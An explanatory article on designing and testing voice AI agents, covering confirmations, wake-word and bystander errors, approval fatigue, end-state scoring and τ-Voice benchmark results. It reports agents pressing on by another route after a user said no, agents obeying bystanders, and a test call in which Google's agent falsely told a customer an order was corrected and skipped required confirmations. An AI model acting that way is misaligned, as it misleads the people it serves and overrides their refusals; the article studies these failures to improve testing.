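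Sending a text message to the wrong person is more like getting the destination wrong, though the harm isn't measured in syllables. A speech recogniser's confidence score also reflects only whether it identified the words correctly, so the score can be as high as possible for a "yes" that came from the television.

### When "yeah" isn't an answer

People say "yeah" and "uh huh" to show that they're following. *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus* places such acknowledgements in the middle of a scale that begins with continued attention. An agent listing its proposed changes may therefore hear "yeah" before the user has heard the last one, and it shouldn't count that as approval of the whole list. For an action it can't reverse, the agent could finish its question before accepting an answer, and require a more specific one, such as "send it".

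Long confirmations are also hard to follow by ear, because the listener can't go back to the first item. But checking every item separately is tedious. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a conversation and recommends confirming related items together. For a dinner order, an agent might say "Nine items, £46, going to your mother's house" and put the full list on a screen. The address is worth saying because a mistake there would spoil the whole order.

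### Televisions and bystanders

Many smart speakers and phones wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", before they start sending audio to a server. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, 2020) played 13 days' worth of television, news and recorded speech through a loudspeaker to 11 smart speakers about a metre away. The researchers counted how often the devices activated when nobody had said the wake word or a related word.

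| Wake word | Accidental activations | Average per 24 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 198 | 15.2 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 7.7 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 1.8 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 0.7 |

The smart speakers activated on "a lesson" instead of "Alexa" and on "a city" instead of "Hey Siri". A second check on the company's server rejected about half of the false activations overall, but the share varied with the wake word and was nearly all for Cortana.

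Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to similar devices. The highest rate of accidental activations they found was 0.95 per hour. Both studies used devices from 2019 and 2020, so current rates may differ. They counted activations rather than unwanted actions, which happen only if the next words sound like a request.

A wake word doesn't identify the person who speaks next. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested 400 commands in synthetic voices. In one version, the user gave the command. In another, a different person gave it from farther away after a short pause, and the agent should have stayed silent.

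The best of six untrained models stayed silent for only 14% of the bystander's commands, and it often failed to choose the right tool for the user's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystander's. The models could recognise a command without using the speaker's voice to decide whether to obey it.

Training helped a great deal. A trained version of Qwen3-Omni ignored 91.3% of the bystander's commands and chose the right tool for all of the user's commands. But when the bystander sounded as close as the user, it ignored only half of the bystander's commands, so an agent trained this way might still obey someone at the same table. The trained model also stayed silent for only 52% of recordings in which people talked to themselves, the way someone might say "I really ought to cancel the dentist."

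Recognising a familiar voice isn't enough to decide who may give commands. Smart speakers use voice profiles to personalise their answers, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that a similar voice or a recording can fool them. A household may want to let guests play music but not send messages. For messages and payments, an unlocked phone or a tap on its screen is better evidence of permission than a voice.

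People sometimes adjust their own behaviour instead. In a card game described in *Everything Counts*, one player answered another's question by holding up three fingers and mouthing "trois", apparently aware that a voice agent could hear him.

### Eighteen thousand cups of water

By August 2025, the restaurant chain Taco Bell had put voice ordering in more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers complained about glitches, and some played pranks, such as ordering 18,000 cups of water, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. The company began to reconsider which tasks needed a person.

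Confirmation protects speakers from being misheard, but reading that order back wouldn't stop the prank, because the customer would happily confirm it. Limiting quantities and sending anything unusual to an employee would protect the business from deliberate orders like this.

Taco Bell has since expanded the system to more than 890 restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The article also reports that employees stepped in on 22% of 120 test visits to three chains in 2025. The rate was 30% at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. These differences are weak evidence for ranking the systems, because the article strongly favours Bojangles' supplier and an employee may step in for reasons other than an error. Still, the overall rate shows that the systems often relied on nearby employees.

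### Approval without attention

Frequent requests for approval can make people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence of this from a coding study in which researchers replaced one of its coding agent's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

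Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss.

Some users turn off confirmation prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without the user checking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

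Agents could instead ask users to confirm only a few consequential steps. Anthropic's usage figures give this some support, since users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users may reject many plans because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they at least seem to read them.

Fewer prompts won't be enough on their own. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and they took about twice as long to judge clearer prompts. People might accept that delay once a day before a payment, but not before every calendar lookup.

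A user could also set standing rules, such as "never text anyone without asking me". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies such rules for people without a software background. These rules can be too broad. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own permission rules, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules in practice allowed any command.

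When a speaker refuses, the agent also needs to work out what they are refusing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* rejected several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. A speaker who says no to texting Jon probably doesn't want the agent to email him either. Some systems let the user change an action as well as approve or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This suits speech, where people naturally give answers like "yes, but don't say it's the dentist."

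### Undoing an action and reporting what happened

An agent should offer to undo something only if it can. For the dentist appointment, an honest offer would be "I can move it back if nobody has taken Friday at eleven."

A short delay can give the speaker time to stop a message. The software could hold the text to Jon for 30 seconds after the agent says it is about to send it. Once Jon has the text, moving the appointment back makes the text wrong, so the agent has to offer to send him a correction.

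Unfinished tasks can also leave changes behind. If a user asks Gemini to prepare an order but doesn't complete the purchase, the items may stay in the basket. Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't. The agent's final report should therefore cover every part of the request, including anything it left half done.

| What the tools returned | What the agent should say |
|---|---|
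| The move succeeded and the text failed | "Your Friday dentist appointment is now on Tuesday at half past three, but my text to Jon Reyes failed. Shall I try again?" |
| The move failed | "I couldn't move your dentist appointment. It's still on Friday at eleven, and I haven't texted Jon." |
| The move returned no answer, and the calendar can't be read | "I don't know yet whether your dentist appointment has moved. I haven't texted Jon." |

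The agent shouldn't treat a missing answer as a failure, because the practice may have moved the appointment before the connection dropped. If the agent then tries Wednesday, it could change a booking that had already been moved to Tuesday. Before trying another day, the agent should check the calendar and, if possible, the practice's own record.

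## Testing the whole system

Testing one stage of an agent can't show whether a person who asks it to move an appointment would get the result they want. To test the whole agent, a tester plays it a spoken request, lets it work in a copy of the calendar, and then compares the calendar and the sent messages with what the speaker wanted. Under this method, called end-state scoring, the agent can mishear a word or make an unnecessary tool call and still pass, as long as the right things changed and nothing else did.

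### Writing down the right result

The tester writes down the correct end state before running anything. For the dentist request, it has five parts: Thursday's appointment hasn't moved, Friday's has moved to one of the two openings, Jon Reyes has received one message giving the new time, John Reeves has received none, and nothing else has changed.

A tester who accepted only the Tuesday opening would fail agents that did nothing wrong. Published tests contain errors of this kind. When Sierra released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, it corrected wrong expected actions in its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Outside audits had found many of these errors.

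The test then needs a voice to give the assistant its instructions. OpenAI advises developers to begin with synthetic recordings of single requests, move on to saved recordings, and finish with a simulated caller who holds a whole conversation. The assistant and its tools stay the same throughout. A recording can't answer a question such as "Jon Reyes or John Reeves?", so only the simulated caller can test what happens after the assistant asks one. Recruited people can answer too, but they cost more and don't repeat a request in exactly the same way.

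A simulated caller is a language model that follows a script, and a speech synthesiser reads the model's lines aloud. In the script for the dentist request, the caller might want Friday's appointment moved, accept either day, and mean Jon Reyes, but give the surname only if the agent asks.

After the run, a program compares the two end states, and the tester checks what the agent told the caller. OpenAI points out that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove that the software did the work. The tester should check the recording as well as the agent's text, because the voice may have said a different time from the one in the text. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* introduced tools for judging recordings of whole conversations, on the grounds that a transcript can look complete and still miss what happened.

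In all three of these runs, the agent moves Friday's appointment to Tuesday at 15:30 and leaves Thursday's alone.

| Who has the message | What the agent tells the speaker | End state | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Reyes | "It's on Tuesday at half past three, and I've told Jon Reyes." | right | true |
| John Reeves | "It's on Tuesday at half past three, and I've told Jon Reyes." | wrong | false |
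| Jon Reyes | "It's on Wednesday at four, and I've told Jon Reyes." | right | false |

Only the first run should pass. The second updates the calendar correctly but messages the wrong contact, and all-or-nothing scoring gives it the same zero as an agent that did nothing. That is harsh, but the speaker now wrongly believes that Jon has the new time. A developer should also record the result for each of the five parts, because the zero alone doesn't show that the agent failed at choosing the contact.

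The third run would pass a check of the calendar and messages alone, and the speaker would turn up a day late.

### Once or every time

The usual score, pass@1, counts a single attempt at each task, but people who use an agent every day also need it to succeed repeatedly. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test of typed customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes on all k attempts. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

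Two invented agents show why both figures are useful.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always completes three quarters of the tasks and never the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Has a 75% chance on every task, every time | 75% | 0.75⁴ = 32% |

The developer of the first agent can look for what the failed tasks have in common. The second agent can do every task, so its developer has to find out what varies between runs.

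A tester who runs each task n times and sees c successes can estimate pass^k by asking how many of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a task succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 50%.

The notation is easy to misread because pass@k usually means that at least one of k runs succeeds, as it does for Bogavelli and colleagues. The second agent in the table has a pass@4 of 99.6%. That measure suits a programmer who can try four pieces of code and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a task like messaging Jon, who would receive all four attempts.

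### How τ-Voice simulates a phone call

In March 2026, Ray and colleagues adapted an existing text test to phone calls and called it τ-Voice. It has 278 customer-service tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telephone company. It keeps the text version's databases, tools and correct end states, so a voice agent's score can be compared with a text agent's. The voice agents also get some advice for phone calls, such as to ask callers to spell their names.

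GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, a synthesiser speaks them, and software adds noise and the effects of a phone line. The caller and the agent exchange audio in 0.2-second slices, so both can talk at once. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The agents keep time by the audio they receive, not by the clock, so the simulation can pause while the caller's model runs.

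| | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | two American voices | five voices, including speakers from Dhaka, Sichuan and Senegal |
| Line | phone-quality sound | the same, with dropouts and muffling |
| Background | silent | a street or a room with people talking or a television on, and about one sudden noise a minute |
| Caller's behaviour | waits for the agent to finish | interrupts, coughs, says "mm-hmm" and speaks to other people |

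To pass, an agent has to leave the database in the right state and give the caller the information the task requires. A language model judges whether the agent gave that information, since it can be worded in many ways.

### What the voice agents scored

Ray and colleagues tested one audio-native model each from xAI, OpenAI and Google. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 reasons step by step before it answers.

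| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, typed text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, typed text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI, clean calls | 48 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| xAI, realistic calls | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| OpenAI, clean calls | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| OpenAI, realistic calls | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Google, clean calls | 45 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| Google, realistic calls | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

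The voice agents completed 31–51% of the tasks on clean calls and 26–38% on realistic ones, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. Ray and colleagues' summary for general readers attributes this gap largely to voice itself, but the table doesn't support that because the voice and text agents use different models. GPT-4.1, which read perfect typed text, beat the best voice agent on clean calls by only three points. On the telecom tasks, xAI's agent did much better by phone than GPT-4.1 did in writing. GPT-5's better reasoning probably explains a large part of its lead. Measuring how much speech lowers the score would require testing the same model in both voice and text.

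The drop from clean to realistic calls is better evidence of how sound affects performance, because each company's model was tested on both. Scores fell by 13 points for xAI, 14 for OpenAI and 5 for Google, though Google's agent started from a lower score.

The averages also don't show which agent suits which job. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean retail calls and 28% of the telecom ones, while xAI's agent had its best results on telecom.

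### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added one kind of difficulty at a time to the clean retail calls to find out which part of a realistic call lowered performance.

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| With accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
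| With everything | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

On average, accents lowered scores by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but these averages don't describe any of the three agents well. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by 1. Turn-taking was the biggest problem for Google's and OpenAI's agents, but it slightly raised the score of xAI's agent.

The figure for accents also reflects other features of the voices. The instructions for the Bengali voice specified slow, distracted speech that seems to come from far away, and those for another voice specified faint room noise. An agent that did badly with these voices may have struggled with the distance as much as with the pronunciation.

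xAI's agent scored nine points higher with every difficulty at once than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents. It's hard to see how a barking dog would help, and chance is a simpler explanation. They ran the clean and realistic retail calls twice, and OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean ones in the reported run and 67.5% across both, so the other run must have come out at about 64%. That is a seven-point difference with nothing changed. The overall drop from clean to realistic calls held up for all three agents when the researchers combined both runs.

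The agents also behaved differently in conversation. OpenAI's answered every caller and always stopped when interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, acknowledgements and side remarks that needed no response. xAI's ignored 57% of them, but it interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns.

The paper's text lists Google as the agent that interrupted least, at 21%, but its tables give a lower rate for OpenAI, 14%. In the detailed figures, OpenAI has the lowest rate in all three kinds of task, so the sentence about Google is almost certainly a mistake.

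### Ninety-one failed calls

Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls and recorded the first serious error in each. The calls came from two groups of tasks. The first group was tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both completed using text but most voice agents failed on clean calls. The second was tasks that most voice agents completed on clean calls but not on realistic ones.

| First serious error | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
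|---|---|---|
| The agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| The agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| The agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| The agent stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| The simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Identifying the caller was the main obstacle in both groups, but better hearing would fix only some of these calls. In 29 of the 91, the first serious error was a reasoning or execution error, such as cancelling the wrong item or losing track of the conversation, and these errors persisted when the transcript was accurate. The line between hearing and reasoning errors is blurred, though, because the reviewers counted a failure to ask for a spelling as a reasoning error. A call in which the agent misheard "Patel" and didn't ask could have gone in either category. The reviewers initially agreed on 76 of the 91 calls and settled the others by discussion.

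In one test call, Google's agent spoke for three minutes to a simulated customer named Mei Patel. She wanted to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the one with the fewest pieces and correct her address, which required four changes to the database: one to her profile, one to each of two orders, and the exchange.

The agent found the jigsaw and offered the customer a 500-piece one. She said "Yes, please", heard nothing for about five seconds, and moved on to her address. The agent corrected her profile, then falsely told her that it had also corrected one of the orders. It never made the exchange. She thanked it and hung up. If the shop had asked her how the call went, she might have given it full marks, but the end-state check found three of the four changes missing.

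End-state scoring also missed a policy violation, because the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asks for confirmation. The shop's policy required the agent to state each change and get a "yes" before making it, but the agent changed the profile address as soon as Patel said the correct one, without reading it back.

### Higher scores since March

In a later account for Sierra, Ray and colleagues report that the best voice agent's score on this test rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Most of the increase came with the xAI model, which reasons before it acts. This fits the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the text version, and it suggests that weak reasoning had limited the voice agents at least as much as poor speech recognition.

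The 67% score is uncertain. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the same Grok model scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran τ-Voice itself. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private and gives other testers a script for generating similar ones, so some of the gap may come from the voices.

By late November 2026, the best scores had risen again. The middle column comes from Artificial Analysis's *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard for speech-to-speech models. The leaderboard now uses τ-Voice 2.0 and averages three runs. The last column comes from a separate test in which people talk to the agents.

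| System | τ-Voice 2.0 (%) | Tasks completed with human callers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 79.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5 | 87.4 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6 | 89.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1 | 93.2 |

Unlike the others, GPT-Live-1 was tested with a simulated caller that worked in real time, and the voice model had extra instructions to pass the reasoning and tool calls to a second model. Its three-point lead over Grok therefore doesn't establish much. In October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) claimed a record for resolving customer-support calls, and a month later Grok was third on this list.

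The old and new versions of the test may not be comparable either. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live score 39.8% and 37.7% on the τ-Voice 2.0 list, exactly as they did in the spring. Repeated runs of a new version would be unlikely to reproduce both scores to the decimal place, so Artificial Analysis probably carried the older results over. If so, the list mixes results from two versions of the test, and its rankings may not be a fair comparison.

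### When people make the calls

The human callers in the last column had shorter tasks, such as ordering a takeaway or booking a first dental appointment. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, an agent succeeds if it makes every final tool call the task needs, with the right arguments, and takes no other final action. The score excludes conversations the company judges ineligible.

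All six agents in the table completed at least 85% of these jobs, including two that managed less than 40% on τ-Voice 2.0. Extended thinking more than doubled Gemini's score on the long simulated calls, but the version without it did slightly better with people. The human test is probably the closer guide for something like the dentist request. τ-Voice is more useful for a company that wants an agent to sort out a mobile contract.

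Each caller also spoke to two unnamed agents and chose the one they preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* turns these choices into a rating, where higher is better. In one edition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its lowest reasoning setting was rated 1046 and completed 74.6% of its tasks. OpenAI's GPT Realtime of August 2025 was rated only 944 but completed 89.4%. The gap in completed tasks is too wide to be due to chance. People evidently choose an agent for reasons besides task completion, perhaps its voice or its timing. Callers can also easily miss a failure, as Mei Patel's call shows.

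### How much of a score is luck

A test contains only some of the tasks that callers might bring, and a different selection would give a different score. For a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 67% on 278 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 278) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 73%.

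If the published figure is the average of the three domain scores, as in the March paper, the margin is closer to 6 points, because the 50 airline tasks then count as much as the 114 tasks in each of the other two domains. The airline score alone has a margin of about 13 points, so ranking agents by it means little unless the gaps between them are large.

Running every task three times reduces the margin of error by averaging out the luck of single runs, but not by as much as running 834 different tasks would.

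Sierra's and Artificial Analysis's figures for Grok are 15 points apart. That gap is too large for this kind of error to explain, particularly as both used the same set of tasks, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way.

### Running the same tasks four ways

A score for the whole system doesn't show a developer what to fix. The developer can find out by giving the same agent the same tasks in four forms, each closer to a real call than the last. The scores here are invented, and the agent is a cascade with the same text model in every row.

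| What the text model receives | Tasks completed | Lost since the row above | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 85% | | |
| A perfect transcript of speech | 80% | 5 points | fillers, self-corrections, codes in spoken form |
| The recogniser's transcript | 65% | 15 points | wrong or missing words |
| Live audio, through the recogniser | 55% | 10 points | early cut-offs, interruptions, delay |

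The agent fails 15% of the tasks even from written text, and improving the speech side won't fix those failures. It loses another 30 points when the instructions are spoken. Half of that loss occurs when the recogniser's transcript replaces the perfect one, so the developer should begin there. If the dentist request succeeds from the perfect transcript but fails from the recogniser's, the developer can compare the two and look for the word that changed.

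Chiba and colleagues made the first three of these comparisons in Talk2Agent. τ-Voice doesn't allow them, because its text and voice scores come from different models. An audio-native model has no recogniser to swap out, but a developer can still compare its performance on written text, on recorded speech given one turn at a time, and in a live call.

The losses can overlap. A perfect recogniser might raise the live score from 55% to 70%, if timing still lowered it by 10 points. But if the system cuts a caller off mid-sentence, the transcript will be missing words however good the recogniser is, so the gain could be smaller.

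Small losses also need a careful comparison. If the agent completes 85% of one set of 278 tasks and 80% of a separate set of the same size, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same tasks both times narrows that margin. Suppose 20 tasks succeed only from written text and 6 succeed only from the perfect transcript. The net loss is 14 tasks, or 5 points, with a margin of about 3.5, so some of the loss is probably real. The developer can also read through the 20 tasks that failed only from the transcript, which will be more useful than the percentage.

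### Callers who aren't people

τ-Voice depends on its simulated callers, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. A real customer might hang up when an agent asks for the surname a third time. Tools also respond instantly in the simulation, so the callers never have to sit through a slow database search. Both of these should make the scores too high.

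Other features make the calls harder than many real ones. The callers follow instructions to give short answers and withhold details until the agent asks. They also make mistakes, which caused 14 of the 91 failures. If the same share held for all failed calls, an agent that scored 50% might have scored up to 58% without the callers' mistakes. But the share may differ across all failed calls, because the reviewers chose tasks that agents had completed under easier conditions, either in writing or on clean calls.

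The callers read the agent's words as text, so they can't mishear a date. The reviewers could understand the agents' speech in all 91 calls, so this may not matter much in a quiet room, but a caller on a noisy street would miss some words.

The choice of language model to play the caller could also more than double an agent's score in Bhosale and colleagues' test. Sierra tried to limit this problem in τ²-bench, the text test on which τ-Voice builds, by giving the telecom callers their own tools and settings. What the callers could do then depended on the state of a simulated phone, not on what the model made up.

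Synthetic accents may also differ from real ones. A synthesiser prompted to sound like a man from Dhaka produces one version of that accent, and all the Bengali calls use it. Real speakers vary, and some of their habits may never appear in synthetic speech. The 18 points that xAI's agent lost are a good reason to test it with real callers, but they don't measure how well it would serve them. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative.

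A tester can check a simulated caller by having people make a sample of the same calls. If the agents rank in the same order and fail for the same reasons, the simulation is probably good enough for comparing them, even if all the scores are too high. Real conversations also help to show which failures a test should produce. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked users of a chat service to choose between spoken replies and say what was wrong with the one they rejected. Early in a conversation, users mostly complained that the model had misheard. From about the eleventh turn, they more often complained that the answer itself was poor. A test made up of single recorded requests would therefore give too much weight to hearing.

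### Tests written by sellers

Three of the four people behind τ-Voice worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Newcomer's *Customer Support & Dictation Loom Large* reports that the company raised $950 million in May at a valuation of $15.8 billion. It's not obvious which way Sierra's commercial interest would bias the test. Sierra has published both low scores for the bare models, which suggest that a business needs a specialist like Sierra to make them work, and fast-rising scores, which suggest that voice agents are ready to buy.

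The company has also released the tasks, the scoring program and the simulator, so Artificial Analysis could run the test, and it got a lower score for Grok. Keeping the official voices private stops model makers from training on them but makes Sierra's own figures harder to reproduce.

The choice of what to test may matter more than any bias in the scoring. Newcomer reported in the same month that cascades were still the dominant design among companies building voice products. τ-Voice can test them, but Sierra said in May that it had not yet published a comparison, and the τ-Voice 2.0 list covers only full-duplex models. A business that already uses a cascade would have to run the test itself to find out how its agent compares.
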